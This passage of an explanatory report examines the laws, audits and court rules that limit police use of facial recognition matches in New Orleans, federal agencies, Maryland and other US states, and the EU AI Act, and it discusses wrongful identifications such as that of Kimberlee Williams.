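None of this would make a detective check an alibi. A reviewer who compares faces should not know about a candidate's criminal record, but the investigator who receives the name needs to know where that person lives and was at the time. Giving the two jobs to different people would protect the comparison without hiding evidence that might clear the suspect. Detroit's settlement requires such evidence before a line-up, since a witness may only repeat the software's comparison. But nobody has compared detectives who work under such a rule with those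 who do not. Researchers could give both groups a case file with a convincing match and an alibi available on request, and count how many in each group ask for the alibi.

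## Audits and laws that limit what a match can justify

Councils and legislatures have written rules that require evidence besides the match, but nobody has measured whether detectives make fewer mistakes under them. Most of the rules also require police to report their searches to somebody outside the force. How well the rules protect people depends on whether police report every search and on what counts as other evidence.

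### New Orleans

The city council of New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in 2020. Investigators could still use a match "if it was dropped into their lap", as council member Eugene Green put it in a Governing article. In 2022, under pressure from the police, the mayor and a civic group, the council replaced the ban with rules. The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022) reports that officers did not need a judge's approval to search. The force had no software of its own, so officers sent their requests to the state's fusion center.

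According to Biometric Update, the ordinance let police search only with still images, after the event and in violent crime cases, and it prohibited live alerts. More than one person had to review each search, and officers could not arrest anyone on a match alone. Every quarter, the police had to send the council figures on searches, matches and arrests, along with the suspects' demographics.

The council's consultant, AH Datalytics, counted 13 searches between October 2022 and July 2023, according to Verite News (2023). Five produced a possible identity, two of those were "bad matches", and none led to an arrest. Few forces publish how many of their retrospective leads were wrong, so the figure is useful, but with only five leads, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. If the fusion center followed the rules, more than one reviewer had accepted each bad match.

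During the same period, officers also got matches from Project NOLA, a non-profit run by a former police officer, Bryan Lagarde. It has more than 200 facial recognition cameras on businesses and homes in the city. The cameras compared passers-by with a privately maintained watchlist and sent alerts straight to officers' phones. The alerts began in 2023, according to the ACLU, though Lagarde dates the system to 2022. The quarterly reports included none of these alerts, and many people learned of them only when the Washington Post described the system in May 2025. Lagarde told Michigan Public (2025) that he had been open about the system from the start.

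The New Orleans City Council saw only what the police chose to report. Those reports covered 13 searches in nine months, while Project NOLA's private cameras scanned the streets continuously. An auditor with access to Project NOLA's alert log, or to the app on officers' phones, could have found the missing alerts by comparing those records with the police reports.

Police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick paused the alerts in April 2025, after the newspaper's questions, and then asked the council to loosen the rules, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). Agaro (2025), writing for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, explains that a proposed ordinance would authorise the live system. The ACLU of Louisiana objected that real-time alerts are incompatible with the careful manual review that the 2022 rules required. The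 council put off its decision in September 2025, when Project NOLA was still sending matches to the state police and federal agencies, which a city ordinance does not govern.

The council can question the police chief and change the rules, but a quarterly total does not help someone officers stopped because of a false alert. In this case, the total did not include the alert.

### Federal agents

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined seven law enforcement agencies that used outside face search services between October 2019 and March 2022. GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) found that all seven had started without requiring any training. Six of them together had records of about 60,000 searches made while they required no training. Stewart and Kukucka attribute these searches to untrained users, but some of the users had trained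 voluntarily. At the FBI, however, only 10 of the 196 staff who had used one service had completed any training, although officials had told the bureau's internal overseers that certain staff had to.

FEDagent's *Training Gaps in Facial Recognition Tech Leaves Federal Agents Vulnerable* reports that two of the seven agencies, Homeland Security Investigations and the Marshals Service, required training by April 2023.

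The agencies accepted all ten of the GAO's recommendations and have carried out seven. The FBI made training compulsory in December 2023, and the Justice Department issued an interim policy the same month. Customs and Border Protection let its two services expire and created a course for staff who use any others. Immigration and Customs Enforcement now checks each year whether its account holders are trained. The other three recommendations concern privacy requirements. Two were still open at the Justice Department in January 2026, with no completion date, and one at the Department of Homeland Security in June 2025.

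An earlier audit, GAO (2021), recommended that agencies track which non-federal face search systems their employees use. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives has only partly done so. An agency that does not know which systems its agents use cannot check whether they are trained to use them.

The GAO sees much more than the New Orleans council did, because it can analyse training records and interview officials. But it closes a recommendation once an agency has adopted the requested policy or procedure, without testing whether trained staff make fewer mistakes. In laboratory studies, training has brought small and inconsistent gains. In its ten recommendations, the GAO did not ask any agency to count its wrong leads. The GAO cannot fine an agency or order it to do anything, and a misidentified person gains no legal claim from the audit.

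Some members of Congress support a bill that would require federal biometric systems to have explicit authorisation from Congress (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*).

### Maryland's 2024 law

Maryland has one of the most detailed state laws, which took effect on 1 October 2024. Under Maryland General Assembly's *Criminal Procedure* (2024), police may use facial recognition to investigate only these crimes, or attempts to commit them:

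- crimes of violence, human trafficking, stalking and hate crimes
- first- or second-degree child abuse, and child pornography
- certain weapon offences
- importing fentanyl
- aggravated cruelty to animals
- acts that pose a substantial and ongoing threat to public safety or national security

Maryland police may also search for a fugitive whom another state has charged with an equivalent crime. The public safety category can be read broadly, but the list does not include ordinary theft or fraud. Under Maryland's law, police could not have run the searches that led to Robert Williams over stolen watches, Nijeer Parks over shoplifting or Angela Lipps over bank fraud without stretching the public safety category.

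The law also bans searches with sketches and the live use of facial recognition in criminal investigations. Officers may not tell a witness before a line-up that software picked out the suspect. Someone with the required annual training must independently verify each result before police use it. The state's training programme was not due until June 2026, 21 months after the law took effect.

A match can support a warrant application, but prosecutors cannot introduce it at trial. If police break the rules on searches, courts must exclude the match and any evidence that came from it, with some exceptions. This is the law's strongest penalty, but it helps only defendants whose cases get far enough for a judge to rule.

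This law requires prosecutors to disclose that police used a face search, which system and databases they used, and the results that led to further investigation. That would have exposed the hidden search in the Ohio murder case. But it gives defendants less than the New Jersey appeal court ordered for Francisco Arteaga, because they have no right to see the candidates police ignored.

Each force audits itself every year by 1 October. It must show the audit on request to the attorney general, the public defender or prosecutors, but not to the public. Each force also publishes an annual report by 1 February, which goes to the legislature through the governor's office. Anyone may sue a force to make it comply, whereas in Britain the planned watchdog could seek a similar injunction. The law does not create a right to damages.

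### The first compliance reports

The Montgomery County Police Department, which polices suburbs of Washington, ran 71 facial recognition searches in 2025, according to its *MCPD 2025 Facial Recognition Annual Data Report*.

| System | Searches | Leads | Share that gave a lead | Leads with race recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cogent (police, driving licence and identity card photographs) | 41 | 20 | 49% | 3 |
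| Face Detective (police photographs) | 30 | 6 | 20% | 5 |
| Both | 71 | 26 | 37% | 8 |

Robbery and homicide account for 46 of the searches. Five of the 26 leads were children aged 15 or 16. The force recorded race for only eight of the leads, six of whom were Black, and eight is too few to draw conclusions about the other 18. The law requires information on race only if the government records that police search contain it, and many apparently do not.

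The report lists two searches under drug laws without naming the substance or the offence. The only drug offence on the statute's list is importing fentanyl, so a reader cannot tell whether those searches were lawful. The force states that it found no unauthorised use.

The report also omits how many leads were wrong and how many led to an arrest, because the law does not require either figure. New Orleans has a weaker ordinance but did report its bad matches.

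An earlier return, Montgomery County's *Facial Recognition Annual Data (FRAD) Report*, gives a total of 34 searches, but its figures for the two systems, 20 and 15, add up to 35. It also reports five possible matches from the first system but lists six people. The mistakes are minor but easy to find by adding up the columns, which suggests that nobody checked the figures before the county published them.

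### What "sole basis" leaves open

In Maryland, a match may not be the "sole basis" for probable cause, and most police policies in the United States contain a similar phrase. Like the Kentucky judge's word "uncorroborated," this wording leaves unclear how little extra evidence is enough.

The case of Kimberlee Williams shows how little police have accepted such limits. Her lawyers wrote to three Maryland forces asking for apologies and new rules. The letter to Prince George's County police (ACLU, 2026) gives her side and quotes the investigators' documents. In late 2019 and early 2020, a woman impersonated bank customers in Maryland and withdrew thousands of dollars. The bank's investigator circulated a crime alert, and someone who has never been identified responded with a face search that suggested Williams, who lived in Oklahoma.

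The investigator's first memo, to Montgomery County police, mentioned the software. Ten days later he wrote to two other forces that the impostor "was recognized as" Williams, a suspect in the earlier case, but did not mention the software. A Montgomery County detective warned colleagues by email that he did not know how the bank had identified her and would need separate verification. The detective who took over the Prince George's case still applied for a warrant, writing that Williams "was recognized from earlier ID Thefts" and that her prison photographs matched the bank's pictures.

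One face search produced the earlier case, the recognition and the photo comparison, which look to a magistrate like separate pieces of evidence. Williams spent six months in jail in 2021, first in Oklahoma and then in Maryland, before prosecutors in three counties dropped the charges. The detective had records of her arrests in Ohio and Oklahoma but none from Maryland.

The odds calculation used for the Detroit line-ups also gives a rough estimate of how much each kind of extra evidence changes the probability of guilt. Suppose the person on the search report initially has a 25% chance of being guilty.

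| Extra evidence | Chance of finding it if the person is guilty | Chance if the person is an innocent lookalike | Chance of guilt afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| An arrest record, after a search of police photographs | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| A witness picks the person from a line-up | 60% | 50% | 29% |
| An officer looks at both pictures and sees a match | 67% | 21% | 52% |
| The person's phone was near the scene | 80% | 1% | 96% |

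The line-up and phone figures are invented. The officer's figures come from the untrained reviewers in Edakoth and colleagues' experiment, who had clear photographs, so the 52% is probably too high for a picture from a shop camera. Courts do not define probable cause as a percentage, but none of the first three rows gives much assurance that police have the right person, even though each includes something "additional" to the match. An arrest record adds no evidence here because everyone in a database of arrestees has one.

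Maryland's wording is stricter than the phrase "sole basis" suggests, because the extra evidence must be "independently obtained" and "establishing probable cause". Under a literal reading, police need enough other evidence to arrest the person without the match. A court could also read the wording loosely and require only that the match and the other evidence be sufficient together. The law does not make clear whether a line-up or an officer's own comparison counts as independent.

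The state police could have specified in their model policy what further verification a match needs, as the ACLU asked them to in August 2024, according to ACLU of Maryland's *MSP Developing Model Statewide Facial Recognition Policy that Needs to Protect Marylander’s*. Maryland State Police's *Final Facial Recognition Model Policy* (2024) requires a second authorised user to verify each lead, but that user compares the same two faces again. Wessler told Government Technology that the state police had written a "book report on state law". County policies are no clearer. The Anne Arundel County Police Department requires "further investigation" after a match, and Prince George's County requires "further verification".

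Even a strict reading of the statute might not have protected Williams. It covers technology used "by or at the direction of" a law enforcement agency, and her match came from a search that an unknown party ran for a bank. The ACLU therefore wants police to refuse all matches from outside entities. A narrower rule would require detectives to ask how any outside identification was made and tell the magistrate the answer. That would have exposed the problem in her case without making police ignore a genuine lead.

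David Rocah, a lawyer at the ACLU of Maryland, calls the failures in her case a predictable result of the state's refusal to specify what further investigation a match requires. The state made that choice in 2024, three years after her arrest, so it cannot have caused the arrest, but it could lead to similar failures in future cases.

### Other states

Since 1 July 2025, Indiana police who have used facial recognition to identify a suspect may not hold a line-up unless other evidence supports the belief that the suspect committed the crime (Indiana Code, *Use of facial recognition technology*, 2026). The rule is close to Detroit's but applies statewide. Under another section of the Indiana Code (2026), a defendant can use a breach to support a claim that a witness picked the wrong person. The rule has no effect when police skip the line-up and rely on an officer's own comparison, as they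 did with Williams. Like Detroit's settlement, it does not specify how strong the other evidence must be.

By 2025 nearly two dozen states had some restriction on facial recognition, according to ID Tech's *States Advance Facial Recognition Laws Amid Absence of U.S. Federal Regulation* (2025). Montana and Utah require a warrant for most police uses. The judge reviews the request before the search, when nobody knows whom the software will suggest, and so cannot spot problems with the match, such as a suspect who lives 1,000 miles away.

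The Florida bill *HB 875* (Florida Senate) would require officers to have an evidence-based reason for putting someone in a line-up and would limit the use of facial recognition. If such a rule had been in force in 2024, Jacksonville Beach police would have needed a reason besides the 93% score to show Robert Dillon's photograph to a witness. Janoski (2026), in *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software*, reports that the sponsors of similar proposals in New Jersey want to learn how police use the technology before they choose the restrictions.

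### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, treats live and retrospective use differently. Article 5 bans police from using live facial recognition in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to counter a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist threat; and to look for suspects in listed serious crimes, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

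Even then, the member state must have passed a law that allows live use, and police must assess how the use would affect fundamental rights. A court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours. São Paulo's watchlist, with its many child support debtors, would not qualify, and neither would the broad lists that London's police use at crime hotspots. Brazil's Senate bill has a similar structure, but its exception for recapturing fugitives is much wider.

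Article 26 requires police to get approval from a court or an administrative authority within 48 hours when they run a retrospective search for a particular suspect or convicted person. It exempts the "initial identification of a potential suspect" based on facts directly linked to the crime. That exemption seems to cover the most common kind of search, in which police have a camera image and want a name, as they did in the searches that led to Alvi Choudhury and Robert Williams.

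Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it. On the assumptions in the table above, confirmation by two reviewers whose errors were independent would raise the chance of guilt from 25% to about 77%, compared with 52% if only one reviewer confirmed it. But national or EU law can exempt police from this check if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, and a member state that does so removes it from cases where a mistake can lead to someone's detention.

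In 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which include those on retrospective searches and the two-person check.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Limits on live use, advance approval, notification and annual reports | 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on adverse decisions based solely on a live match | 2 February 2025 |
| Fines for breaking the limits on live use | 2 August 2025 |
| Right to complain to the supervisory authority | 2 August 2026 |
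| Approval, records and annual reports for retrospective searches | 2 December 2027, previously 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on adverse decisions based solely on a retrospective match | 2 December 2027, previously 2 August 2026 |
| Two-person check | 2 December 2027, previously 2 August 2026 |

The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring older high-risk systems into line.

Data protection authorities do most of the supervision. Police must notify them of each live use, and the authorities report yearly to the European Commission, which publishes combined figures. The Act requires these reports to include the number of requests for approval and their outcomes, but not the number of false alerts. For retrospective searches, police will have to record each use in the case file, show it to the authorities on request and send them annual reports, leaving out sensitive operational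 details. An authority that reads the files could compare the searches with what happened to the people identified, which the Maryland legislature cannot do from its annual returns.

The maximum fine for unlawful use of live facial recognition is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. Each EU member state decides to what extent public bodies can be fined, so a police force may face no fine.

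The Act's ban on decisions based "solely" on a match has the same weakness as the American rules, because police can point to the officer who looked at the pictures. A misidentified person could counter with a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, in which the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a computed score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. That case concerned a different law, but a court could apply the same reasoning to an officer who approves whatever match the software returns.

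Someone whom police wrongly identify can complain to the supervisory authority. The EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems, subject to exceptions in national law. It is unclear when this right will take effect in practice, because the EU has postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. The Act offers no compensation, so the person has to seek it under national law or the EU's directive on police data, which entitles people to compensation for damage from unlawful processing.
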